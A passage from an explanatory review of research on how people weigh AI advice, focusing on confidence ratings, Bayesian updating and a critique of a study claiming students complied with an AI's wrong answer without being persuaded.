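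Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, made a more direct comparison by presenting the same information to people either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. They regard the ability to tell the two apart as a major part of taking advice rationally. The design also provides a stricter baseline than asking people to answer again without showing them a number. If a figure moves people by 0.3 when they think it is advice and by 0.1 when they think it is arbitrary, only the 0.2 difference can be credited to its being advice.

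Moving toward an AI's answer is not always anchoring bias. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, distinguishes irrelevant anchors, which should not affect the answer, from anchors that are sensible starting points. For example, the sale price of a three-bedroom house is a good first guess at the price of the four-bedroom house next door. The answer from an AI that is usually about right is also a good first guess, and someone who ignored it to avoid being anchored would do worse.

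Anchoring is also mainly a worry about numbers. A participant who switches from Rome to New York hasn't drifted partway toward anything.

### When people know how good the adviser is

People can also revise their answers less than their opinion of the adviser seems to warrant. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested 89 people with seven artificial advisers. On each trial, participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, drew a line to show which way they thought the dots were heading, and gave the probability that their line was within 10 degrees of the true direction. They then saw the adviser's line and confidence, drew a final line, and learned the true direction. Some advisers were more or less accurate than the participant, some were more or less confident, and some gave confidence ratings that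 predicted their own mistakes unusually well or unusually badly.

Participants in the first experiment had to learn all this from experience. The weight of advice averaged 0.36 across the seven advisers, although the advisers were about as accurate as the participants. The pooling rule gives a weight of 0.5 when accuracy is equal. When asked after each block of trials, participants put their own accuracy at 55% on average and the adviser's at 56%. Both estimates were too high, but they were nearly equal, so a failure to notice how good the advisers were doesn't seem to explain the low weight.

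In the second experiment, the researchers showed participants their own accuracy and their adviser's before each block, along with details of both parties' confidence. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.35. Disclosure brought their answers no closer overall to those of a statistical model that made the best use of all the information available to them. They gave less weight than the model did even to an adviser whose accuracy was 20 percentage points above their own. People did respond to differences between advisers, but in the first experiment a gap in average confidence affected the weights about as much as an equal gap in accuracy, even though the more confident advisers were no more likely to be right.

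Zonca and colleagues conclude that people have the information but combine it badly. If so, the weight of advice is a poor guide to what someone thinks of an adviser, because people who rated the adviser as their equal didn't weigh its advice equally with their own judgment. This evidence is strong because the result has few social explanations. The advisers were openly artificial, and participants earned money for accurate final answers.

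Participants may, however, have believed in the moment that their own line was the better one. An opinion about accuracy over a whole block isn't the same as a belief about the dots one has just seen. In the first experiment, people's confidence in their initial answers averaged 69%, well above the 55% they gave themselves in retrospect. But they rated their confidence before the advice and not after it, so the experiment can't show whether their final lines matched what they then believed.

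The payment rule also complicates the benchmark of 0.5. Participants earned money for answers within 10 degrees of the truth. If the two lines were 80 degrees apart, a line halfway between them would be 40 degrees from each, and would miss if either had been accurate. Someone who thought that one party had seen the motion and the other had guessed would do better to choose one of the two lines. The payment rule can't explain the whole shortfall, since the researchers' model allowed for such details trial by trial and people's weights still fell about 0.16 below the model's.

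### Advice that changes belief but not the answer

A weight of zero is just as ambiguous. Suppose Nadia guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets and the AI says 103. She sees no point in changing her answer over three sweets, so she leaves it at 100. But she is now more confident that her guess is about right.

In six experiments covering the full range of distances between advice and people's own estimates, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people gave the most weight to advice at intermediate distances and less to advice that was very near or distant. People who received near advice were much more likely to keep their original number. The researchers suggest that each person has a "region of practical equivalence", within which the advice seems to be the same answer as their own. Earlier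 studies, including Yaniv's, had reported that people give more weight to advice the closer it is to their own estimate, but those studies had sorted either the distances or the weights into a few broad categories, which could hide what happened at very short range.

Yet the closer advice was to a person's initial estimate, the more it raised their confidence. Schultze and colleagues call this social validation and count it as a way of using advice that the weight can't measure.

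It is often a reasonable thing to do. Suppose Nadia's uncertainty about the jar follows a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and she considers the AI an independent and equally good judge. If the AI also says 100, the best combined estimate is still 100, but the standard deviation falls to about 14. Her chance of being within 10 sweets of the truth rises from 38% to 52%. The weight of advice follows only the centre of the curve, which hasn't moved, and misses the narrowing. (On this simple model the curve would narrow just as much if the AI had said 200. Real people are less sure how good either party is, and a large disagreement gives them reason to doubt both.)

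The calculation depends on the adviser being independent, and people don't seem to check this carefully. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) gave people estimates from three advisers, who were either drawn at random or picked because their estimates were close to the participant's own. Advisers picked for agreeing with someone provide little evidence that she is right, yet people could end up more confident in their less accurate judgments. These advisers also agreed with one another, which might have been what raised people's confidence. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, added advisers who agreed among themselves but were far from the participant's estimate, and found that confidence depended mostly on closeness to that estimate.

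Advice may also change what people believe about questions the adviser hasn't yet answered. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, report that people who receive advice make better first estimates on later questions, before they see advice on them. Someone who learns from the AI that jars hold more sweets than she thought will make a higher first guess about the next jar. The weight of advice measures only how far she moves from that guess, so it leaves out what she learned from earlier advice.

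## What an unchanged confidence rating shows after a changed answer

A changed answer alone doesn't show whether the AI persuaded someone, and confidence ratings seem to supply that information. If someone switches to the AI's answer but feels no surer than before, she may seem only to have gone along with it. Nguyen and Do (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, drew this conclusion about a group of Vietnamese undergraduates. Many of the students adopted a wrong answer that an AI gave them, while their confidence stayed about the same. To Nguyen and Do, this suggests that "behavioral compliance can occur independently of genuine persuasion".

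People can change an answer without being persuaded, as some students in Asch's conformity experiments did. But an unchanged confidence rating is poor evidence that this has happened, because people rate their original answer before the advice and their new answer after it.

### A question about Hollywood

Nguyen and Do tested whether small changes in how students receive an AI's answer would make them rely on it less. Their students read a paragraph about Hollywood from an English examination and answered one multiple-choice question about it. The paragraph says that nearly everybody who matters in show business is drawn to Hollywood sooner or later, and adds in brackets "and plenty who aren't". The question asked who these people were. The right answer was A, people less well known in entertainment. Option B was people who don't live in Hollywood, and option D was people who aren't welcome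 there.

The AI's answer was C, people unlikely to achieve celebrity status. Nguyen and Do had used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an LLM made by Anthropic, to prepare this answer and a misleading explanation in advance. According to the explanation, the bracketed phrase contrasts with stars, so it must mean people who come to Hollywood with little chance of becoming stars.

Two of the four groups answered both before and after seeing the AI's response. In one, 42 students answered alone and rated their confidence, then did both again after seeing the response. In the other, 30 students did the same but began with some guidance from the AI on how to approach the passage. The researchers describe this guidance in one place as pointing toward the right answer and in another as misleading, so its effect on the first answers is hard to guess. Students rated their confidence on a five-point scale from 1 (0%,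 "not confident at all") to 5 (100%, "very confident").

| | Delayed AI answer (42 students) | Delayed AI answer with guidance (30 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A (correct), before and after | 15, then 9 | 14, then 6 |
| Chose C (the AI's answer) | 17, then 27 | 7, then 16 |
| Chose B or D | 10, then 6 | 9, then 8 |
| Confidence rose | 10 | 7 |
| Confidence fell | 6 | 8 |
| Confidence stayed the same | 26 | 15 |

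The share of students choosing C rose from 40.5% to 64.3% in the first group and from 23.3% to 53.3% in the second. Both increases were statistically significant, but the changes in confidence were not (*p* = 0.37 and *p* = 0.96). Nguyen and Do suggest that disagreeing with an apparently authoritative AI made the students uncomfortable, and that they complied to relieve the discomfort.

### The argument step by step

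Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. After seeing the AI's answer, students moved to it.
2. Their confidence did not rise.
3. If the AI had persuaded them, their confidence would have risen.
4. So they complied without being persuaded.

A larger study could resolve the statistical doubts about whether confidence stayed level, but it could not justify the assumption that persuasion raises confidence. That assumption is false even for people who update their beliefs perfectly and report them honestly.

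When a student picks A and then switches to C, her first confidence rating is about A and her second is about C, so the difference between them doesn't measure a change in her confidence in either answer. The assumption sounds right because it holds in a very common case, where the AI agrees with the student's first answer. If she picks C and the AI also says C, both ratings are about C, and the second should be higher if she trusts the AI at all.

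### From 60% to 58%

Suppose a student, Mai, gives A a probability of 60% and B, C and D 13.3% each. She thinks the AI is right 75% of the time and that its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, so it has an 8.3% chance (25% ÷ 3) of picking any particular wrong one. The AI says C. As with Owen and Tariq, her new probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each old probability by the chance that the AI would say C if that option were correct, then rescales the products to total 100%.

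| Option | Belief before | Chance the AI says C if this option is right | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 29% |
| B | 13.3% | 8.3% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| C | 13.3% | 75% | 10.0% | 58% |
| D | 13.3% | 8.3% | 1.1% | 6.5% |

Mai now thinks C is the most likely option, so she switches to it. The AI has clearly persuaded her, since her belief in C has risen from 13% to 58%. But her confidence in her chosen answer has fallen slightly, from 60% for her first answer to 58% for C. On a five-point scale whose points stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, both ratings would be closest to 3, so Mai would be counted among the students whose confidence stayed the same.

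Her rating could have risen or fallen. If she had thought the AI was right 90% of the time, her confidence in C would have been 81%. If she had thought it was right 65% of the time, her confidence in C would have been only 46%, but she would still have switched because her confidence in A would have dropped to 37%. For any estimate of the AI's reliability between 60% and about 76%, she would switch to C but be less sure of it than she had been of A.

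Now suppose her classmate Bao starts with the same beliefs, finds the AI's answer no more plausible than before, and enters C only because that seems to be what the researchers expect. If he rates his new answer honestly, he will report 13%. So among honest students, confidence falls sharply for those who comply and barely changes for those who are persuaded, which is the reverse of the pattern that the argument for compliance relies on.

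### A lower limit on the change in belief

Mai's numbers are invented, but a weaker result holds for anyone who reports honest probabilities. Let *c*₁ be a person's confidence in her first answer, A, and *c*₂ her confidence in her second answer, C. Her final belief in C is simply *c*₂, since C is the answer she has just rated. Nobody asked for her initial belief in C, but it can't have been more than 1 − *c*₁, because A already had *c*₁ and the probabilities add up to 1. It can't have been more than *c*₁ either, as long as her first choice was the option she thought likeliest. Therefore

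rise in belief in C ≥ *c*₂ − min(*c*₁, 1 − *c*₁)

where "min" means the smaller of the two. For Mai this gives 58 − 40, or at least 18 percentage points. Her actual rise was 45, because she had spread the other 40% over three options. The formula allows for the worst case, in which she had put all of it on C.

Cases close to that worst case may be fairly common on the Hollywood question. In the group without guidance, C was the most popular answer before anyone saw the AI's response, so a student who picked A may well have thought C almost as likely to be right.

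When the two ratings are equal, the formula reduces to zero for ratings up to 50% and to 2*c* − 1 above that.

| Rating, the same before and after | Smallest possible rise in belief in C | Rise if B, C and D started equal |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 0 points | 33 points |
| 60% | 20 points | 47 points |
| 75% | 50 points | 67 points |
| 90% | 80 points | 87 points |

A person who was 90% sure of A and is now 90% sure of C has changed her mind almost completely, though her ratings are identical. At 50% or below, an unchanged rating is compatible with no change of mind at all. Someone who is torn equally between A and C can answer A the first time and C the second without learning anything. (For ratings above 50% the formula doesn't need the assumption that she first chose the likeliest option, because 1 − *c*₁ is then the smaller number anyway.)

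The result sets a limit on how much belief changed, and some of that change might have come from looking at the passage again.

Nguyen and Do could apply the formula to the ratings they already have. If the scale is taken at face value, a student who switched to C and marked 4 both times raised her belief in C by at least 50 points. Ratings of 2 both times from a student who switched would show very little. The published results give the number of students whose confidence rose, fell or stayed the same, but they don't separate out the students who switched or include initial ratings.

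### Confidence as a lead over the runner-up

*Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* tested whether people's confidence ratings report the probability that their answer is right. When people made a visual judgment first and then rated their confidence, the ratings overwhelmingly fitted this description. When they had to do both at the same moment, a rougher rule of thumb fitted about half of the people better. Advice experiments mostly ask for the answer first and the rating second, which is the order that favours reading ratings as probabilities.

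Most research on confidence has used questions with two options. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, point out that such questions can't show whether a person is rating how probable her answer is or how far it is ahead of the next-best option. These always rise and fall together when there are two options, but with three or more, one can change without the other.

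Li and Ma showed people clusters of dots in three colours and asked them to imagine the clusters as three groups of people seen from above, each wearing a different colour of shirt. Participants said which group a black dot belonged to, then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. In all three experiments, the difference in probability between the chosen group and the runner-up explained the ratings better than the probability of the chosen group did. This was true even when participants learned the right answer after every trial, although the advantage was smaller in that case.

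If Mai rates her confidence this way, persuasion will lower it. Before the advice, A led the other options by 60 − 13, or 47 points. Afterwards, C leads A by 58 − 29, or 29 points. Her belief in C has more than quadrupled, but her chosen answer now has a serious rival, which it didn't have before. Li and Ma's task had no adviser, and its scale had no percentages, so people may behave differently when asked for a probability. Still, the compliance argument works only if persuasion reliably raises the rating, and their finding suggests another way persuasion might lower it.

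Changing an answer but not the confidence rating is also common when there is no adviser to comply with. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* reports experiments in which people judged which way dots were moving and reached toward a target that recorded both their answer and their confidence level. Occasionally they changed course on the way. One of the four participants changed only the answer on 2.57% of trials and changed both the answer and the confidence level on 1.30%. For another, the figures were 1.31% and 0.40%. So these two kept the same confidence level in about two-thirds and three-quarters of their changed answers. Some of those matches must be coincidence because there were few levels to choose from, but a five-point scale would also produce some matches by chance.

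### Ratings that follow the answer

Defenders of the compliance reading can reasonably reply that Bao would report 13% if he were candid, but that someone who enters an answer because the researchers seem to want it is unlikely to tell them he thinks it is probably wrong. He is more likely to enter something close to his first rating to look consistent, in which case compliance would produce an unchanged rating.

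Bao may rate C as he does because he has just chosen it, not because he is covering anything up. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* describes people judging whether lines were longer or shorter than a reference line. Payoffs that favoured one answer could shift their confidence reports without a matching change in how long the lines looked. Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, argue that people rate how consistent a judgment is with their other judgments, not how likely it is to be correct. In their two experiments, confidence followed people's answers closely whatever had biased those answers, and people were unaware of how biased they were. These were all quick visual judgments, so the findings may not apply to reading questions. If they do, a student who settles on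 C for any reason may end up giving it a fairly high rating.

The first rating may also pull the second toward it. In *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification*, witnesses viewed two lineups. Among those who made the same decision both times, the two confidence ratings correlated strongly (0.63 to 0.82). The researchers suggest that confidence carries over from the first lineup to the second. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because witnesses who draw on the same memory twice should feel about equally sure both times. These witnesses also hadn't changed their answers. Still, someone who entered 60% two minutes earlier could easily repeat it.

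Researchers also cannot assume that social pressure affects people's answers but not their confidence ratings. *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* defines conformity as a tendency to match one's confidence to other people's, whether or not one changes sides.

So compliance could easily leave a rating unchanged. This answers the objection that a complier's confidence should collapse, but it doesn't restore the original argument. Only a candid rating could rule out persuasion by failing to rise, so a researcher who makes that argument can't consistently drop the assumption of candour to allow for compliance. If students are candid, an unchanged rating after a switch points toward persuasion, strongly so when the rating is high. If they adjust their ratings to fit their answers, Mai and Bao both report about 60% twice, and a researcher can't tell them apart by their ratings.

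Using the formula to prove that the students were persuaded also requires honest ratings, and nobody checked whether these were honest.

### What the null result can bear

Nguyen and Do's evidence that confidence stayed level is also weaker than it looks. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary *p*-value can be evidence against the claim that there is no effect, but never evidence for it. A value of 0.37 means that data like these would be unsurprising if the advice had no effect on confidence, but they might also be unsurprising if it had a moderate effect.

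In the first group, 16 students changed their confidence rating, and ten of them raised it. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying share of changes that were increases is about 35% to 85%. In the group with guidance, seven of the 15 students who changed their rating raised it, and the interval is about 21% to 73%. Confidence might therefore have risen quite reliably in either group without these tests detecting it.

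Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible can use an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. They decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* gives an example with confidence ratings. Participants' ratings averaged 62.6 with an adviser who seemed trustworthy and 62.9 with one who seemed untrustworthy, and the researchers could conclude that any difference was smaller than their threshold of about two points. They had more than 10,000 ratings to work with, whereas Nguyen and Do had only 72 students who rated themselves twice.

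The ratings may also have been too blunt to register real changes. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reports a study in which people chose between diseases on the basis of evidence whose strength the researchers controlled. When the probability of the likelier disease was 56%, participants who chose it were 62% confident on average. When it was 99%, they were 68% confident. Evidence worth 43 points moved the average rating by six, which is a quarter of one step on a five-point scale. (Participants chose the likelier disease only 68% of the time at either level, so many of them probably hadn't worked out what the evidence implied, and their beliefs may have moved no more than their ratings did.)

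### Switchers in the crowd

Another problem is that the confidence tests included everyone, but the argument is only about people who switched. In the first group, C gained ten students. If nobody abandoned C, ten students switched to it, 17 had already chosen it and heard the AI agree with them, and 15 stuck with something else. The advice should have made the 17 surer of C and the 15 less sure of their own answers, and it could have moved the ten switchers' ratings in either direction. An average change near zero could therefore come from large individual shifts that cancel out.

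Switched answers are often a minority in such data. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's first and final answers both agreed with the AI in 69% of cases, and they switched to its answer in 19%. An average confidence rating across both groups would therefore mostly reflect the answers the AI confirmed. The study of trustworthy and untrustworthy advisers gives some idea of how much the groups can differ. Confidence there averaged 70 when people's decisions matched the advice and 55.6 when they didn't.

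Nguyen and Do's totals show almost nothing about how the switchers' confidence ratings changed. Ten students in the first group became more confident, and if nobody switched away from C, ten students changed their answer. These could be the same ten students, or the increases in confidence could all have come from students whose first answer the AI had confirmed. If they were the same ten, there would be no evidence for compliance, even by the researchers' own reasoning.

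They also used the wrong test for the answers, though this mistake probably weakened their case. They compared the proportions choosing C before and after as if they came from separate groups of students. Because the same students answered both times, the test should have compared how many moved to C with how many moved away from it. If ten moved to C and none moved away, the chance of such a one-sided result would be about one in a thousand, assuming moves in either direction were equally likely, compared with the reported *p*-value of 0.0145. The students' answers almost certainly did move, but without a group that answered twice and saw no advice, we can't tell how much of the movement came from second thoughts rather than the advice.

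All the answers came from a single question whose wrong option was unusually tempting. The AI's explanation of the bracketed phrase is mistaken but plausible, and a student reading in a second language could easily accept it. If the right answer were obvious, as in Asch's line-judgment task, a sudden switch to the AI's option would be harder to attribute to persuasion.

### Rating every option

The remedy is to ask people how likely they think each option is, before and after the advice. They could spread 100 points over A, B, C and D, as Nadia could have done with the possible sizes of the box of tea bags. Mai's points would then fall from 60 to 29 for A and rise from 13 to 58 for C. If Bao answered candidly, he would give A 60 points and C 13 both times, which would distinguish him from Mai.

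With only two options, a single scale is enough. Jones and colleagues converted participants' ratings to a scale from −100 (complete confidence in the answer the adviser argued against) to +100 (complete confidence in the adviser's answer). They then halved the changes, so that a complete reversal counted as 100 points. If zero on their slider means an even chance, as they assume, the halved change equals the change in belief in the advised answer.

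Their results show that the two measures can differ widely. In the third experiment, each participant's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Average confidence in the chosen answer fell from 95% to 81%, while confidence moved 29 points toward the AI's false answer. In the fourth experiment, in which some advisers were human, average confidence in the chosen answer fell from 90% to 78%, while confidence moved 54 points toward the adviser's answer. If we assumed that persuasion raises confidence in the chosen answer, we would have to conclude that no persuasion took place in either experiment.

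Another solution is to ask about one fixed statement. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. Because both estimates were about the same statement, any difference between them was a change in belief.

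The probability estimates showed large changes that a count of switched answers would miss. When participants had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI said "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Someone who moved by that amount would still answer "under 21", but with much less confidence. This average may combine people who ignored the AI with people who reversed their view. Participants who began closer to the middle moved less, by about eight points when the AI contradicted them. An ordinary advice experiment would record a move from 46% to 54% as a switch from "under 21" to "over 21", with confidence unchanged at 54%.

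Measuring beliefs separately from changed answers can also affect what researchers conclude about the advice. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), messages in a highly confident tone moved people's beliefs further toward the AI's position but had no significant effect on how often they changed sides.

Asking people for more ratings doesn't guarantee that they answer honestly. Someone who wants to appear convinced can give C 58 points as easily as she can click on it, though she must also misreport her view of A. Kovach and colleagues addressed this by paying for accuracy. They picked one estimate at random, equally likely to be from before or after the advice, and used it to set the participant's chance of a $6 bonus under a rule that rewards truthful reporting. They told participants that honesty gave them the best chance of the bonus, but gave the formula only at the end, to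 those who asked, because earlier research had found that detailed explanations of such rules can make people report less truthfully.

Researchers should then analyse the switchers separately from people whose first answer the AI confirmed. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) partly does this in one experiment. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and in one condition they saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs, so everyone who received advice had a reason to reconsider. To estimate persuasion, a researcher would compare everyone in such a group with people who answered twice without advice. Comparing only the switchers would mislead, because they select themselves and would look persuaded partly for that reason. To look for compliance, she would check which option each switcher rated most probable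 the second time. A student who answers C but gives A a higher probability has complied, whether or not her confidence has changed.

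## How confidence moves after AI advice

Few experiments ask people how likely they think each option is. Most record one confidence rating per answer. After AI advice, confidence has gone up in some experiments and down in others. Whether a change shows persuasion depends mainly on which answer the person was rating and what she would have said without the advice.

### Surer of wrong answers

The largest rise in confidence comes from experiments on film trivia. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to make them up. The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In each of five experiments, only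 some participants had access to its answers, but everyone could write "I don't know".

Unpaid participants declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions without the AI, depending on the experiment, and between 1% and 6% with it. It made little difference whether they had to ask for the AI's reply or saw it automatically.

They weren't only filling gaps in their knowledge. Unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right. In the experiment where the reply appeared automatically, they got 7% right. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 6%, because one of its 18 stored replies correctly said that the turtle was green. (The score would be 11% if the researchers also accepted a reply that put the football team in white and dark blue. The kit was white and red.)

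Only one of the experiments measured confidence. It had 812 participants, half of whom earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know".

| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

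Nobody recorded what the AI users would have answered alone, so we can't measure how each person's beliefs changed. But people were randomly assigned to have the AI or not, so we can roughly estimate the average change. In the unpaid group without AI, confidence in the chosen answer averaged 29.6. Excluding people who wrote "I don't know" would raise that average to at most 36, which assumes they all rated their confidence at zero. People normally choose the answer they think is most likely, so without the AI, they would have thought its answers were no more likely than that. The group with the AI mostly gave the AI's answers, and their confidence averaged 75.9. If people used the scale to report probabilities, the AI raised belief in its own answers by roughly 40 points.

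This is strong evidence of persuasion, though it depends on candid ratings, and nobody paid participants for those. The fall in "I don't know" answers is much weaker evidence, because an unpaid participant lost nothing by entering the AI's answer, whether or not she believed it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt it was easier to commit when an answer was available, or didn't think to doubt the answer because it was so fluent.

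Payment made people warier of the AI but not much less sure of their answers. They asked for its reply on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and got more answers right, but their confidence fell by only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. In two later experiments, the researchers reminded paid participants of the stakes before every question. Among people with the AI, "I don't know" responses then rose from 2% to 8% in one experiment and from 1% to 7% in the other. Most still answered, and in the last experiment the average paid participant lost about 39 cents over six questions with the AI, compared with about 4 cents without it.

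Choosing to answer for money is weak evidence that participants believed the AI. Under these rules, answering makes money on average only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. But the paid participants without AI answered 79% of the questions, even though their average confidence was only 37.7%. Even if every declined question had a confidence rating of zero, the answered ones would have averaged just 48%. Many of these participants evidently took bets that were bad by their own ratings.

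Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found that people with access to an unreliable AI were more confident. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

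In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with access consulted it on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without access got 46% of the questions right. People with access got 71% right when the chatbot was set to be accurate and 32% right when it was set to be wrong. At the end, everyone rated their overall confidence in their answers, which averaged 77% with access and 65% without.

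Only part of that 12-point rise in confidence was justified. The chatbot was accurate about half the time, so people with access to it got roughly 51% of questions right overall, about five points more than people without it. They also seem not to have noticed how often it misled them. Their confidence fell by an estimated one point for each extra question on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, with an uncertainty range from a fall of nearly three points to a slight rise.

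In a later experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after every answer. Their confidence averaged 82% on questions where the chatbot was available and 78% on a single question where it wasn't. Their confidence was no different when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Shaw and Nave describe surrender as taking the AI's judgment as one's own, which sounds like deference. But their main evidence is that people's accuracy rises and falls with the AI's, which would also happen if everyone typed in the AI's answers without believing them. The confidence ratings don't show whether people believed the answers either, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who had already thought of a wrong answer, such as 10 cents, had good reason to feel surer when the chatbot gave the same one, without having changed her mind. The average ratings combine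 people like her with people who had worked out the right answer and dropped it, and they also include questions on which nobody opened the chat. The result is therefore compatible with both persuasion and compliance.

One finding suggests that belief played a part. In the later experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. People who defer to an AI because they think it is reliable should become more selective about following its advice when they catch it making mistakes. However, the researchers introduced payment and feedback together, and payment alone might have made people check more carefully.

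### Less sure of an answer they kept

Confidence can also fall, even in people who never change their answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each of the 440 participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give that player. They then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence. Next, they saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had set it above or below each participant's own prediction. Participants then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

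Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it. Suppose Priya predicts that the other player gave her $6 and says she is 80% confident. The AI estimates $2. She sticks with $6, but her confidence drops to 60%. Her weight of advice is zero, and she would seem unaffected if we counted only revised answers. But if her ratings are honest, she has moved 20 points of probability from $6 to other amounts.

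We don't know that they went to $2, because a prediction about money has many possible values. Priya may now take $2 seriously, or the advice may only have reminded her that strangers are hard to predict, which would lower her confidence without persuading her of anything.

The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have nothing to do with the AI. People who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, with or without advice. This may explain part of the larger fall among people who rejected the advice, since they probably started out more confident. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence.

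The falling ratings are consistent with partial persuasion but can't establish it. The people who rejected the advice weren't complying, because they didn't give the AI's answer.

An AI may lower people's confidence before it gives any advice. *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which Rémi Sanchez and colleagues had 14 adults judge moving dots, rate their confidence and then see a partner's answer. Participants believed the partner was sometimes a person and sometimes a machine, and the researchers told them both were equally good. They were just as accurate with either partner, but they were less confident in their first answers when they expected to hear from the machine. They also switched to the machine's answers more often. Sanchez suggests they may have assumed the machine was better and lowered their confidence so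 that they would be more ready to follow it.

Fourteen people is a small sample, even with hundreds of judgments each. But if the effect is real, the first rating in an advice experiment isn't a neutral baseline. A participant who would normally be 70% sure might say 60% because an AI is about to answer, and a later rating of 70% would then look like a rise.

### When the AI agrees and when it disagrees

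In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) compared how the same people responded to advice that agreed with them and advice that disagreed. For each of eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, the 81 participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose and rated again. The recommendation agreed with the participant's first diagnosis in four cases and disagreed in the other four, regardless of what that diagnosis was.

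| | Trials | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreed | 324 | +0.96 |
| AI disagreed, all trials | 324 | −0.09 |
| AI disagreed, participant kept her diagnosis | 176 | −0.36 |
| AI disagreed, participant switched | 148 | +0.24 |

After disagreement, participants changed their diagnosis in 46% of cases, but their average confidence hardly moved because two opposite changes largely cancelled out. People who kept their diagnosis became less sure of it, while people who switched were slightly surer of the new diagnosis than they had been of the old one (last two rows of the table).

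The researchers attribute the gap between +0.96 and −0.09 to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already thinks. They argue that a person equally sensitive to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as she gained after agreement. That would be roughly right if she always kept her diagnosis. But Mai, the student in the worked example about the Hollywood question, switched her answer when the AI contradicted her, and her confidence went from 60% to 58% without any bias. If the AI had agreed with her, her confidence would have risen to 93% by the same calculation.

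Röthlingshöfer and colleagues saw that when participants switched, their two ratings concerned different diagnoses, so they repeated the analysis using only the trials where participants kept their first choice. The gap was just as large. However, this excludes the trials where participants' belief in their first diagnosis fell far enough for them to abandon it. The remaining trials are those where disagreement affected participants least, so it isn't surprising that confidence fell by only a third of a point. There may still be some confirmation bias, but the ratings don't demonstrate it.

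The clearest sign of persuasion in this experiment comes from people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them. Both of their confidence ratings were about the AI's diagnosis, so a rise of nearly one point is a rise in belief in the advised answer. Reconsidering the case can't explain much of that rise, since participants also reconsidered when the AI disagreed. People who kept their answer despite the AI's disagreement probably moved partway toward its diagnosis. The ratings of people who switched to the AI's answer suggest persuasion if they were candid, but can't distinguish it from compliance if people simply rated whatever they had just chosen.

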